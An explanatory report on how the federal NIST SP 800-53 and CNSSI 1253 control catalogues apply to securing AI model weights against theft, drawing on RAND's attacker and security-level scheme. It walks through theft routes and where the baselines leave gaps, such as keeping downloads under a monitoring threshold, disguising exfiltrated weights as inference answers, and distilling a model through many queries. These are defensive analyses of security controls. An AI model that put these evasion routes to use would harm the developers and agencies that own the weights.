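# Federal Security Controls for AI Model Weights: NIST SP 800-53 and CNSSI 1253

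## Model weights, control catalogues and baselines

The US government secures its computer systems by choosing safeguards from one catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, published by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For classified and other national security systems, CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), or CNSSI 1253, guides the choice from the same catalogue. The catalogue applies to anything that processes, stores or transmits information, including weapons systems and mobile phones. Some of these systems now run large AI models, whose weights are an unusual asset because most of what the developer spent on data, computing power and research went into producing this one set of numbers.

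### The weights and their copies

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, studied how to protect weights from theft and uses the term to cover all of a model's learnable parameters (RAND, 2024).

Take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes:

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

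Model weights totalling about two terabytes fit on an ordinary hard drive. Copying them out over a network takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and less than half an hour at ten. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, it takes about six months. This is why RAND considers the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders and lists physical bandwidth limits among the measures worth starting on early.

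Stealing model weights means copying them, so the original stays in place and the owner may not notice. Even an owner who notices can do little. An administrator can change a stolen password or revoke a stolen encryption key, but stolen weights keep working for whoever has them. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure fixed before training. RAND put the computing cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The developer's usage limits and monitoring apply only to the developer's own service. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

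A working model exists in many copies at once. The training cluster saves snapshots during training, and a storage system keeps the finished version. Each group of inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, loads a full copy into the memory of its AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. One running copy of the 2-terabyte model needs at least eleven accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each. There are also backups, and copies in partner companies' clouds or on a customer's premises. RAND sorts the places that need protection into five environments: training, research, internal use, public access through a programming interface, and installation at another organization.

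A thief needs only the least protected copy of a model's weights. RAND includes "additional (less secure) copies" in its list of 38 ways to steal weights, and one of its most urgent recommendations is to centralize all copies on a small number of monitored systems. Safeguarding weights therefore has to begin with an inventory of where they are stored.

### How the catalogue works

NIST divides its numbered controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, PE for physical and environmental protection, and SR for supply chain risk management. Many controls have enhancements, numbered in brackets, which add a function or make the control stronger. An organization that selects an enhancement must also select the control it extends. NIST numbers controls and enhancements in the order it added them, so a higher number does not indicate greater strength.

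In AC-3(2), AC is the family, AC-3 is the access enforcement control, and (2) is its second enhancement, dual authorization, also known as two-person control. AC-3 requires a system to enforce the access rights that the organization has approved. It has fifteen numbered enhancements, two of which NIST has withdrawn. Under dual authorization, the system will not carry out an action until two authorized people have approved it. The requirement is one sentence with a blank. The organization must "enforce dual authorization for" the "privileged commands and/or other organization-defined actions" that it fills in. NIST recommends the enhancement against insiders, suggests rotating the duty so that pairs do not learn to collude, and warns about using it where safety may depend on an immediate response.

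The catalogue calls this blank a parameter, which is unrelated to the model's trillion parameters. This one is open, but others offer a fixed list of options. Whatever the organization writes becomes part of the control, and an assessor checks the system against the completed sentence.

How well this control protects weights depends almost entirely on which actions the agency writes into that blank. If it wrote "copying weight files out of the storage system, and changing the list of accounts that can read them", no single employee, and no intruder with a single employee's credentials, could export the model through the approved route. If it wrote only "deleting audit logs", the control would be complete and an assessor could pass it, but one administrator could still take 2 terabytes of weights. The catalogue also lets an organization use a control several times with different values, so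 the agency could require two people for exports and a different pair for changes to the encryption keys.

The current text is Release 5.2.0 of August 27, 2025. NIST (2025) issued it in response to an executive order on cybersecurity, and it deals mainly with the safety of software updates and patches. It added one control, SA-24, and two enhancements, but did not change AC-3(2) or the baselines. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a running page last updated on July 24, 2026, lists no later release. The update is easy to miss because NIST published it through an online reference tool and as data files, while the 492-page PDF still has the December 2020 text.

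### From catalogue to working system

An agency implements only some of the controls in the catalogue. It follows NIST's Risk Management Framework, a procedure set out in SP 800-37. Suppose an agency wants to run the 2-terabyte model on its own servers.

After some preparation, the agency categorizes the system under FIPS 199, a mandatory federal standard. It estimates the harm from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), integrity (someone alters it) or availability (the system is down when people need it). It rates each loss low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. For example, the agency might rate theft of the weights high, tampering with them moderate, and an outage low, since staff could manage without the model for a day.

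A companion standard, FIPS 200, then reduces the three ratings to one by taking the highest, a rule known as the high-water mark:

system impact = max(high, moderate, low) = high

The impact level determines the baseline, the starting set of controls. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B) contains these baselines. Ross and Pillitteri summarize them as one security baseline for each impact level, plus a privacy baseline that applies at every level. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists 149 controls and enhancements in the Low baseline and 370 in the High baseline. SP 800-37 also allows an organization to assemble its own set of controls without starting from a baseline.

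The high-water mark is a crude rule that works poorly for model weights. The agency in the example rated availability low, but its system still gets the High baseline's availability controls, including backups and an alternate storage site. Both create more copies of the file that the high rating was meant to protect from theft.

An agency can fix this through tailoring, the part of the selection step in which it adds, removes or adjusts controls to suit the system and records its reasons. For model weights, it could relax some of the availability controls. It would also have to choose to add dual authorization, AC-3(2), because myctrl.tools lists AC-3 in all three security baselines but AC-3(2) in none. Without that addition, a federal system can meet the High baseline in full and still let one person copy the weights.

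Agencies do add controls in this way. The revision history of the U.S. Department of Education's (2025) access control standard shows that in December 2022 the department added AC-2(3) (disabling unneeded accounts), AC-5 (separation of duties) and AC-6 (least privilege) to its own version of the Low baseline. The department evidently considered NIST's minimum insufficient even for its least sensitive systems.

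When many organizations face the same problem, one of them can tailor the controls for all of them by publishing an overlay, a set of additions, removals and filled-in parameters for one kind of technology, information or setting. NIST (2020) links to a public repository of overlays from its page on the baselines. An overlay for model weights could fill in the blank in AC-3(2), so that each agency would not have to work out for itself which actions the control should cover.

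The agency then implements the controls. NIST distinguishes controls that a system inherits from those that its owner has to provide. The servers that hold the model might inherit guards and door locks from the data centre and login checks from an agency-wide service, while the rule on exporting weights would be specific to that system. Inheritance saves money, but NIST points out that it also creates a single point of failure. This matters for weights because one flaw in the shared login service would expose every copy that the service protects.

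Assessors then test whether each control is in place, works as intended and produces the result the agency wanted. They report their findings to a senior official, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The system cannot run without this authorization to operate. The official can accept known weaknesses, so an authorized system may still have serious ones.

Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. It takes a lot of work for a model, because every new version, backup and inference cluster adds a copy of the weights that the original assessment did not cover.

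### Whom the rules bind

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and the White House budget office's Circular A-130 together make a minimum set of the controls, and the Risk Management Framework itself, mandatory for federal information systems. NIST defines a federal information system as one that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or another organization operates on the agency's behalf. National security systems are exempt from the act and follow CNSSI 1253.

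A private AI laboratory that trains a model on its own cluster and sells access to the public does not have to follow SP 800-53, though NIST encourages it to. If the laboratory runs the same model for a federal agency, the rules cover the system that runs it. The rules apply to systems based on their federal use, so they may not cover the training cluster, even though it holds identical weights and a theft from it would do the same damage.

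### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

A federal agency rates a system by the harm that a loss would cause. The rating reflects little about who might cause the loss, which matters because a safeguard that stops an amateur may fail against a foreign intelligence service. RAND based its scale on the attacker instead. It defines five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and a matching security level for each. AI companies have since adopted the levels in their own security frameworks.

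| Attacker class | Matching security level |
|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who launch untargeted mass attacks | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2: can likely stop most professional opportunistic attacks |
| OC3: crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders |
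| OC4: leading state-backed groups on standard operations, which the top nations can mount more than 100 times a year | SL4: can likely stop most of these standard operations |
| OC5: the most capable states on the handful of operations they care about most | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these top-priority operations |

RAND said in 2024 that SL5, its highest security level, was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

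To decide which measures belonged at each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They helped score how feasible each of the 38 attacks was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then placed defences against each attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on it. Eight attacks were rated infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against them.

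RAND's SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171, a shorter NIST list for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest grade in the federal program that assesses commercial cloud services against SP 800-53 baselines. SL5 requires protection equivalent to that given to top secret intelligence. Each of these is only one of many requirements for its level, so a system that meets FedRAMP High may still fall short of SL4. Starting at SL3, the first level that covers insiders, more than one person must approve sensitive dealings with the weights, but NIST's High baseline omits dual authorization.

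RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens and others calling such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

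## The SP 800-53 High baseline applied to a store of model weights

Suppose an AI developer keeps its 2-terabyte model in one storage system. A training cluster saves snapshots there, and inference servers load finished versions from it. The developer rates the system high-impact and applies all 370 controls and enhancements of the High baseline, without adding any others. It sets the controls' parameters to suit model weights. NIST doesn't specify parameter values for model weights, so the values in this example are illustrative.

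NIST's High baseline includes CM-12 (information location), which requires an organization to document where it keeps specified information and who can access it. Here the developer specifies "all files containing weights, including snapshots, backups and caches on local drives". The resulting inventory includes the copies that three availability requirements add: CP-6 (alternate storage site), CP-7 (alternate processing site) and CP-9(5) (transfer of backups). CP-9(8) does require the developer to encrypt the backups.

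### A stolen employee credential

An attacker who tricks a researcher into revealing a password should still be unable to log in, because all three security baselines include IA-2(1) and IA-2(2), which require a second proof of identity. But after login the researcher's computer holds a session token, a temporary pass that stands in for both proofs, and malware can copy it. In November 2023 NIST added one control and three enhancements that cover login services, cryptographic keys and tokens. None of them is in a baseline, and NIST told organizations they could put off the changes until Release 6.0.0, which had no release date.

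Once the attacker is logged in, three controls determine what the account can reach:

- **AC-2, account management**, requires the developer to approve, review and remove accounts. Under AC-2(3), it disables accounts within 24 hours once they have been inactive for 30 days. Under AC-2(11), accounts that can read weights work only from company workstations on the research network.
- **AC-3, access enforcement**, requires the system to apply those permissions every time someone asks for a file.
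- **AC-6, least privilege**, limits each person to the access that their work requires. Most employees only send prompts to the model, so they get no access to the files. Under AC-6(7), the developer reviews the list of readers every month.

With these settings, most employees' credentials are useless for stealing weights. The credential of a researcher who can read the files is another matter. AC-2(12) requires the developer to monitor accounts for "atypical usage", which it defines as reading more than 20 gigabytes of weights in a day from outside the two clusters. A patient thief can stay just under the limit:

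2,000 gigabytes ÷ 20 gigabytes per day = 100 days

The developer could catch this by also counting each account's total over several months. A thief who copies the weights all at once is harder to stop, because AC-2(12) requires the developer only to monitor and report unusual use, not to block it. A full copy at ten gigabits per second may finish before anyone reads the alert.

### A malicious administrator

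The storage administrator can reach the weights without stealing a password. PS-3, personnel screening, requires the developer to screen people before granting them access and to rescreen them under conditions the developer sets, which here are every two years and whenever someone moves to a job that involves weights. Screening can reveal past problems, but it may miss someone whom a competitor or foreign government recruits the following year.

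AC-5, separation of duties, requires the developer to divide work that would be dangerous for one person to control. According to NIST's guidance, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the people who administer access should not also administer the audit logs. The developer therefore assigns storage, encryption keys and logs to three different teams. AU-9(2) requires the logs to be kept on a separate system, where the storage administrator cannot secretly delete them.

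AU-6, audit record review, has blanks for how often staff examine the logs and what they look for. The developer fills them in with "daily" and "bulk reads of weight files, exports, and new read permissions". AU-6(6) adds a comparison with physical access records, which could show that an administrator's account was active while its owner was out of the building. Under AC-2(13), the developer disables an account within 15 minutes of finding evidence that its holder intends to steal weights.

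Most of this helps the developer find out what happened. A daily review works well against fraud because a company can often reverse the payment, but nobody can recall a stolen model. AC-5 separates duties but still lets each administrator act alone within their own. If the storage administrator's job includes exporting files, that one person can still export the weights.

Dual authorization (AC-3(2)) would prevent this, but the High baseline omits it. The baseline also omits the catalogue's four other dual-authorization enhancements, which cover audit logs (AU-9(5)), system changes (CM-5(4)), the deletion of backups (CP-9(7)) and the wiping of storage media (MP-6(7)). For weights, CM-5(4) is the most important of the four, because an administrator who can change the system alone may be able to switch off the two-person rule.

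### An outside intrusion

This attacker starts without an account and breaks in through a flaw in an internet-facing server. SC-7, boundary protection, requires the developer to monitor and control traffic at the system's outer edge and at key points inside it. SC-7(5) requires the developer to block all traffic it has not specifically allowed. The developer allows the storage system to communicate only with the training cluster, the inference fleet and the backup site, and uses SC-7(21) to isolate these systems from the office network.

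SI-4 (system monitoring) requires the developer to look for attacks and unauthorized connections. SI-4(4) extends this to incoming and outgoing traffic, with blanks for how often to monitor and what counts as unusual. The developer enters "continuously" and "any transfer from the storage system to a new destination, and any inference server that sends out more data than its answers should require".

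These rules keep the storage system off the internet, but the inference servers have to read the weights and answer public requests, so there is always a permitted path from the weights to the outside world. An attacker who takes over an inference server can split the weights file into pieces and send them out disguised as answers.

SC-7(10), *Prevent Exfiltration*, is the enhancement aimed at this problem. It requires an organization to prevent information from leaving without authorization and to test whether information can get out. The organization sets only the frequency of the tests. Suggested techniques include watching for malware that contacts outside servers, disconnecting unneeded external interfaces, and comparing the volume and type of traffic with the normal pattern. A fixed cap on outgoing bandwidth would be another technique.

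SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests. For model weights, the tests may be more useful than the general duty to prevent theft. Every quarter, for example, the developer could put a 2-terabyte dummy file in the storage system and have a team try to smuggle it out. NIST's High baseline doesn't include SC-7(10). It does include penetration testing (CA-8), but the developer could limit those tests to breaking in and never learn whether an intruder could get 2 terabytes out. FedRAMP's High baseline does include SC-7(10), according to Cloudaware's list of its controls.

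SC-49 would make the internal boundaries harder to break. It requires "hardware-enforced separation and policy enforcement mechanisms" between security domains that the organization defines. The developer could put the storage system and accelerators in one domain and the customer-facing servers in another. A hardware device between them could pass only prompts and answers in a fixed format. csf.tools' *SC-49* does not list the control in any of NIST's baselines, including three for industrial equipment.

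The High baseline does not include SC-49, which requires hardware-enforced separation, so the developer can meet the baseline with software firewalls and virtual machines. NIST's guidance describes hardware enforcement as the stronger mechanism. One flaw in the separating software could let an intruder cross into the part of the system that holds the weights, and a state-backed attacker has the resources to look for such flaws or buy them.

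### A tampered component

The High baseline's supply chain controls address the risk that someone at a supplier, a shipping company or a repair shop alters a network card before it reaches the data centre. They require the developer to assess suppliers (SR-6), agree with them on how they will report compromises (SR-8), run a programme against tampering (SR-9) and check for counterfeits (SR-11). SR-10 requires inspections and leaves blanks for what to inspect and when, which the developer fills in with "accelerator servers, network cards and storage controllers" and "on arrival and after every repair".

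Once the servers are installed, PE-3 (physical access control) requires the developer to check everyone who enters the building and to escort visitors. PE-3(1) adds a check at specified areas, in this case the locked cages that hold the storage and inference servers.

SI-7 requires tools that detect unauthorized changes to software, firmware and information. The developer applies it to server firmware, storage software and finished weight files. For each weight file, the developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents, and checks the file against it whenever an inference server loads the model. This protects against an attacker who modifies the weights to give the model a hidden behaviour. The check works only for saved versions, because weights change at every step of training and there is no correct hash to compare them with.

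SI-7 cannot detect theft of the weights, because copying a file leaves its hash unchanged. A tampered network card could send out a copy of everything it carries while every weight file still passed its integrity check.

### A discarded disk

A failed drive that the developer returns to the manufacturer may hold only a fragment of the model, because the storage system spreads each file over many drives. A drive from an inference server is more dangerous if the server cached the model locally, because the drive could hold all 2 terabytes.

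MP-6, media sanitization, requires the developer to wipe or destroy media before disposing of them, reusing them or letting them leave its control. The developer applies this to "every drive that has held weights, including failed drives and caches" and specifies shredding, since a broken drive may not respond to an erase command. MP-6(1) requires staff to approve, track and verify each disposal, and MP-6(2) requires testing of the sanitization equipment.

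Encryption provides a second safeguard. SC-28 requires the developer to protect specified information at rest (in storage), and SC-28(1) requires it to do so with cryptography. SC-12 covers the keys and has a blank where the developer fills in its rules for creating, distributing, storing and destroying them. The developer keeps each drive's key on a separate key server and deletes the key when it retires the drive. Even if the shredding contractor then sells the drive, the buyer can't read the 2 terabytes of data on it.

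Of the five routes, this is the one that the High baseline closes most completely.

### Other omissions

Dual authorization, SC-7(10) and SC-49 are not the only relevant parts of the catalogue that NIST left out of all three security baselines.

| Control or enhancement | What it would add for weights |
|---|---|
| AU-13(3), unauthorized replication | Searches for copies of the model outside the company |
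| CM-14, signed components | A block on unsigned software and firmware, which SI-7(15) in the High baseline partly covers |
| IA-3(4), device attestation | Proof of a server's configuration before the storage system sends it weights |
| SC-12(6), physical control of keys | Keys that stay with the developer when a cloud provider encrypts the files |
| SC-28(3), cryptographic keys | Protected storage for the keys, for example in dedicated hardware |
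| SI-4(18), covert exfiltration | Analysis of outgoing traffic for weights disguised as ordinary data |
| SI-7(9) and SI-7(10), boot process and firmware | Checks on the code that runs before the operating system and could deceive later checks |
| SI-20, tainting | Hidden markers that could reveal a stolen copy |
| SR-4, provenance | A record of who made and handled each accelerator or network card |

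The High baseline includes IA-3, under which the storage system checks an inference server's identity before connecting to it. A genuine server running an intruder's software would pass that check and receive the weights, so IA-3(4) would be especially useful in this example.

### Weights in use

Encryption at rest does much less against the other four routes. The storage system decrypts files for any account with permission to read them, so someone with a researcher's stolen credential receives readable weights, as does a malicious administrator with the right to export them. Encryption stops an intruder who reaches the drives without the keys, but not one who takes over a server allowed to load the model.

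The weights also have to be decrypted while the model is running, so a fleet of 100 copies, each on at least eleven accelerators, would hold readable weights on at least 1,100 chips. SC-28 does not apply to these weights because they are no longer at rest. The High baseline includes process isolation (SC-39) and memory protection (SI-16), but these depend largely on the operating system, and an attacker who controls it can usually get around them. Protecting the weights from such an attacker requires safeguards built into the chips.

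Least privilege (AC-6) keeps the number of readers low when few people need a file, but researchers who retrain a model or study its internal workings may need the weights themselves. If 200 people have a good reason to read the weights, AC-6 permits all 200 to do so. AC-3 checks whether each person may open the file, but it does not govern what they do with it afterwards.

In SP 800-53, AC-3(3), mandatory access control, prevents people who can read information from passing it to anyone without authorization, while AC-3(4), discretionary access control, allows them to pass it on. NIST includes neither in a baseline, so the developer decides whether to use either one. Mandatory access control works only inside the system, so it cannot protect a file that someone has moved to a laptop. The developer would do better to have researchers run their experiments on the cluster and take away only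 the results.

A retrained model may need a shorter list of authorized readers than the original. In *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the nonprofit MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) point out that a model changed after exposure to sensitive information may reveal it given the right prompts, and conclude that the organization must treat the model itself as sensitive. Permission to read the base model should therefore not automatically extend to a version trained on, say, medical records.

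Finally, a competitor can copy much of what a model does without accessing the weights file. It signs up as a customer, asks a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at roughly four bytes per token, total 4 gigabytes, or 0.2% of the size of the weights. Traffic monitoring would show a busy customer. The competitor does not get the weights, and its model may be worse, but it bypasses every control that protects the storage system.

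The closest match in the catalogue is AC-23, data mining protection, which is not in any of the baselines. NIST wrote it mainly for databases, and its suggested techniques include limiting the number and frequency of queries. The developer could set similar limits on each customer account, but a competitor could spread its queries over hundreds of accounts, and strict limits would frustrate legitimate customers.

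### The case for tailoring

A defender of the catalogue would say that this example misuses it, and NIST's text supports that view. NIST says the baselines do not address certain conditions, including the presence of insider threats and advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-resourced attackers who stay in a system for a long time). An organization that faces either will probably need more controls, according to NIST. A developer of valuable models should assume that it faces both, so meeting the High baseline is not enough.

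The organization does not have to wait for a new standard, because it can add AC-3(2), SC-7(10), SC-49 and everything in the table from the existing catalogue. If it rated availability low, NIST also lets it drop CP-6, CP-7 and CP-9(5), as long as a risk assessment supports the decision and security-relevant information stays protected.

Kressel and colleagues take this approach. NIST had published no version of the catalogue for AI systems when they wrote, so they selected existing controls that address threats to AI. One advantage is that assessors can keep most of their usual procedures. But Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors who rely on criteria from conventional systems may miss threats specific to AI.

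Tailoring works only if the people doing it know what to add, and even specialists can leave the same gaps as the High baseline. RAND's separate table of 19 security measures for model weights includes encryption, restricted access, isolated storage and integrity checks, but not two-person approval or a test of whether data can get out. It also lists regular backups as a protection against theft, though backups create more copies of the weights.

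NIST requires an organization to give a written reason for each baseline control it removes, but not for omitting controls that were never in the baseline. The developer would therefore have to justify dropping the alternate storage site, but not leaving out dual authorization.

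## How CNSSI 1253 selects controls for national security systems

NIST leaves each organization to address insiders and advanced persistent threats when it tailors its controls. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body whose secretariat is at the National Security Agency (NSA), includes protections against both in its baselines. It assumes that the organizations it covers have insider threats, and that skilled attackers are targeting their systems and may already be inside. A system that stores model weights under CNSSI 1253 therefore starts with about 200 controls and enhancements that NIST's High baseline lacks, but these do not include dual authorization for exporting the weights.

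### The legal definition

CNSS issues CNSSI 1253 under National Security Directive 42, a 1990 presidential directive. The instruction applies to every national security system, and agencies follow it wherever it differs from NIST's documents. It sets what CNSS calls minimum standards, which agencies may exceed.

Congress defined national security systems in section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, which sets two conditions a system must meet. The first, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 44, §3552*, is that an agency, its contractor or another organization acting for the agency uses or operates the system.

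The second condition is about what the system does or holds. A system meets it if its function, operation or use involves any of the following:

- intelligence activities
- cryptologic work (making and breaking codes) related to national security
- command and control of military forces
- equipment that is an integral part of a weapon
- work critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions

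A system with none of these functions can still meet the second condition if procedures for classified information protect it "at all times", according to NIST's glossary entry for *national security system*, which quotes the law.

The statute, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, excludes payroll, finance and other routine business systems only from the mission-critical category. A payroll system that runs on a classified network could still qualify as a national security system because of the network.

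An unclassified system can also be a national security system, for example a targeting model built into a weapon. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Security Systems Control Guidance* requires department staff and contractors to use CNSSI 1253 for national security systems at every level from unclassified to top secret. The Defense Department has also adopted the instruction for its other systems.

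The reference to contractors matters because companies often run AI clusters. A similar definition in title 40, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023), covers only systems that the federal government itself operates.

### Changes since 2014

The 2022 edition of CNSSI 1253 replaced CNSS's *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014) and switched from Revision 4 to Revision 5 of NIST's catalogue. CNSS added a privacy baseline for all national security systems and moved the parameter values from a separate appendix into the baseline tables. It also stated that an agency may not remove a control merely because the agency lacks the resources to implement it.

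The 2022 edition also drops a qualifier from the impact definitions. In 2014, CNSS told agencies to read the definitions of moderate and high impact as if they ended with "exceeding mission expectations", because certain missions involve expected losses. An agency might have used that wording to give a lower rating to a model carried on drones it expected to lose.

The 2022 tables predate NIST's November 2023 additions on login services, keys and tokens, and its 2025 addition of SA-24. A statutory note requires the National Manager, the official on whose behalf CNSS issued the instruction, to reevaluate and update cybersecurity requirements for national security systems at least every two years.

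### Three ratings instead of one

CNSS does not use the high-water mark. It keeps the separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. With three possible values for each, there are 27 combinations, compared with NIST's three security baselines:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

The agency begins by rating each type of information in the system. For a store that holds the 2-terabyte model, the ratings might look like this:

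| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and snapshots | High | High | Low |
| Audit logs | Moderate | High | Low |
| Staff accounts | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **Whole system** | **High** | **High** | **Low** |

The agency still takes the highest value, but separately for confidentiality, integrity, and availability. The system is therefore rated high-high-low, whereas under the high-water mark the whole system would have been rated high.

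For each control in its baselines, CNSS specifies which of the three objectives it serves and at what levels. SC-7(10), which prevents exfiltration, comes under confidentiality. CM-14, which blocks unsigned software, comes under integrity. CP-6, the alternate storage site, comes under availability, but only at moderate and high. The store's baseline combines three lists and counts each control once:

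baseline = controls for high confidentiality ∪ controls for high integrity ∪ controls for low availability

The store therefore gets SC-7(10) and CM-14 but not CP-6.

This works well for weights as long as they do not share a system with information that has to be available at all times. If the agency put data for a missile-warning service in the same store, the system's availability rating would rise to high, and the agency would again need the second storage site, which would hold another copy of the weights. The agency can't avoid this by lowering the rating, because CNSS prohibits changing a system's category to get a lighter or heavier set of controls, and each type of information has an owner, possibly in another organization, who sets its ratings.

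### What the weight store loses and gains

A row-by-row comparison of the high-high-low baseline with NIST's High baseline gives roughly this result:

370 − 39 + about 200 ≈ 530 controls and enhancements

Of the 39 that drop out, 38 do so because availability is low. They include the alternate storage and processing sites (CP-6 and CP-7), backup telecommunications (CP-8), emergency power (PE-11) and the transfer of backups to another site (CP-9(5)). The other is IA-12(5), address confirmation, which CNSS left out of all its baselines.

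The 38 availability controls never enter the baseline, so the agency doesn't have to justify removing them. The baseline still requires ordinary backups (CP-9) at least weekly, unless the contingency plan sets a different schedule, so the agency has to protect some extra copies.

The store loses AU-5(2), which requires real-time alerts when audit logging fails, because CNSS treats it as an availability control. Those alerts could reveal that an intruder has switched logging off. But the store keeps AU-5 itself, and CNSS requires its alerts in "near real time", which makes up for most of the loss.

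The additions close several of the gaps in NIST's High baseline, but by no means all of them:

| Control or enhancement | When CNSSI 1253 selects it |
|---|---|
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | Every confidentiality level |
| SC-28(3), protected storage for keys | Every confidentiality or integrity level |
| SR-4, provenance of components | Every level |
| SI-7(9) and SI-7(10), boot process and firmware | Every integrity level |
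| AC-23, data mining protection | Moderate or high confidentiality |
| CM-14, signed components | Moderate or high integrity |
| AU-9(5), dual authorization for audit logs | High integrity |
| AC-3(2), CM-5(4), CP-9(7) and MP-6(7), other dual authorization | Never |
| AC-3(3), mandatory access control | Never |
| IA-3(4), device attestation | Never |
| SC-49, hardware-enforced separation | Never |
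| AU-13(3), SC-12(6), SI-4(18) and SI-20 | Never |

CNSS and NIST differ most on SC-7(10). CNSS requires it even for systems with the lowest confidentiality rating, citing insider threats and advanced persistent threats.

CNSS also selects SC-7(28) for "all systems". This control prohibits direct connections to public networks, such as the internet. A commercial developer whose inference servers answer internet requests would have to put another system between those servers and the internet or justify an exception.

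CNSS adds SC-23(1), which invalidates a session token when its user logs out, and requires users to log out at the end of the working day. These controls limit how long a stolen token works, but the thief may still have several hours, which is more than enough time to copy the weights.

The malicious administrator faces much closer monitoring under CNSSI 1253. AU-14 requires the ability to record what a user does during a session, and SI-4(19) requires extra monitoring of people who pose an increased risk. AU-9(5) requires two people to approve specified actions on audit information, such as deleting it. One person can still export the weights, because CNSS selected dual authorization for audit information but not for the information the system is meant to protect.

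CNSS's access rules also suit weights poorly. At every confidentiality and integrity level, CNSS adds discretionary access control (AC-3(4)), which can let people with access to information pass it on. Its reason is that some users of a system should not see other users' data. For weights, the greater danger is an authorized reader who shares them, so an agency would do well to add mandatory access control (AC-3(3)) itself.

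The figure of 200 also makes the additions look larger than they are. Thirty-two of them are design principles under SA-8, such as reduced complexity and minimized sharing. These may improve a system, but an assessor will find it harder to judge whether a design is simple enough than whether a server blocks unsigned software.

### Fixed parameter values

CNSS fills in many of the blanks that NIST leaves to each organization. An agency can set its own value if it is at least as strict. The illustrative settings for the developer's weight store would pass easily:

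| Requirement | Developer's setting | CNSS's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Disable inactive accounts, AC-2(3) | Within 24 hours, after 30 days without use | Within 72 hours, after 90 days without use |
| Disable the account of a high-risk person, AC-2(13) | Within 15 minutes | Within 30 minutes |
| Review audit records, AU-6 | Daily | Weekly |
| Monitor incoming and outgoing traffic, SI-4(4) | Continuously | Continuously |

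Some of the values settle questions that an agency might otherwise get wrong. For encryption at rest (SC-28(1)), CNSS specifies "all information" on "all system components and media", so an agency can't leave out cached copies of the weights on an inference server. Other values are too weak for model weights, which a thief needs to copy only once. An agency that reviews its logs weekly could discover the theft six days after it happened.

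CNSS sets only parameter values that make sense for every national security system, so it leaves undefined some of the parameters that matter most for weights. These include what counts as "atypical usage" of an account under AC-2(12) and how often to test for exfiltration under SC-7(10). It also sets no values for controls outside its baselines, such as AC-3(2).

For SI-7(9), CNSS requires verification of the boot process on all devices "capable of" it. An AI accelerator that cannot verify its own startup code is therefore exempt, even though it may hold readable weights.

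### Overlays and classified information

The CNSSI 1253 baselines do not address classified information. CNSS leaves it to overlays, along with other situations such as information that needs special protection by law and connections between different security domains.

The overlay for classified information has had several names. NIST's *Closed Isolated Network Overlay* cites it as the Classified Information Overlay of May 9, 2014, Attachment 5 to CNSSI 1253's appendix on overlays. CNSS called it the Classified NSS Overlay in 2022, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents* lists Attachment 5 as the "Classified Systems Overlay."

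An agency that applied only the high-high-low baseline to a classified model would miss several controls that NIST wrote for classified information, because CNSS leaves them out of every baseline. PS-3(1) covers the clearance of people who use a classified system, MA-5(2) covers the clearance of people who maintain it, and AC-19(4) restricts mobile devices around classified information.

Each overlay contains questions that determine whether it applies. An agency may need several, for example one for classified information, one for personal data and one for a device that moves files between networks. If one overlay adds a control that another removes, the authorizing official works with other senior officials to resolve the conflict. After applying the overlays, the agency can still tailor the resulting controls, except those required by law, regulation or policy.

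Other organizations can also write overlays, such as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), which specifies controls for organizations that run national security systems. It builds on a 2011 executive order that required insider threat programs and a 2012 White House memorandum that required agencies to monitor user activity on classified networks. An agency could use it to add safeguards against malicious administrators.

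None of the overlays that CNSS named in 2022 is for AI. CNSS also keeps overlays marked "For Official Use Only" on a restricted website, so a company without government access may not be able to read all the requirements before bidding for work.

### Protections outside the instruction

The controls in CNSSI 1253 are only part of the protection for a classified model. PS-3 requires an organization to screen its staff, but the government uses separate rules to decide who gets a security clearance.

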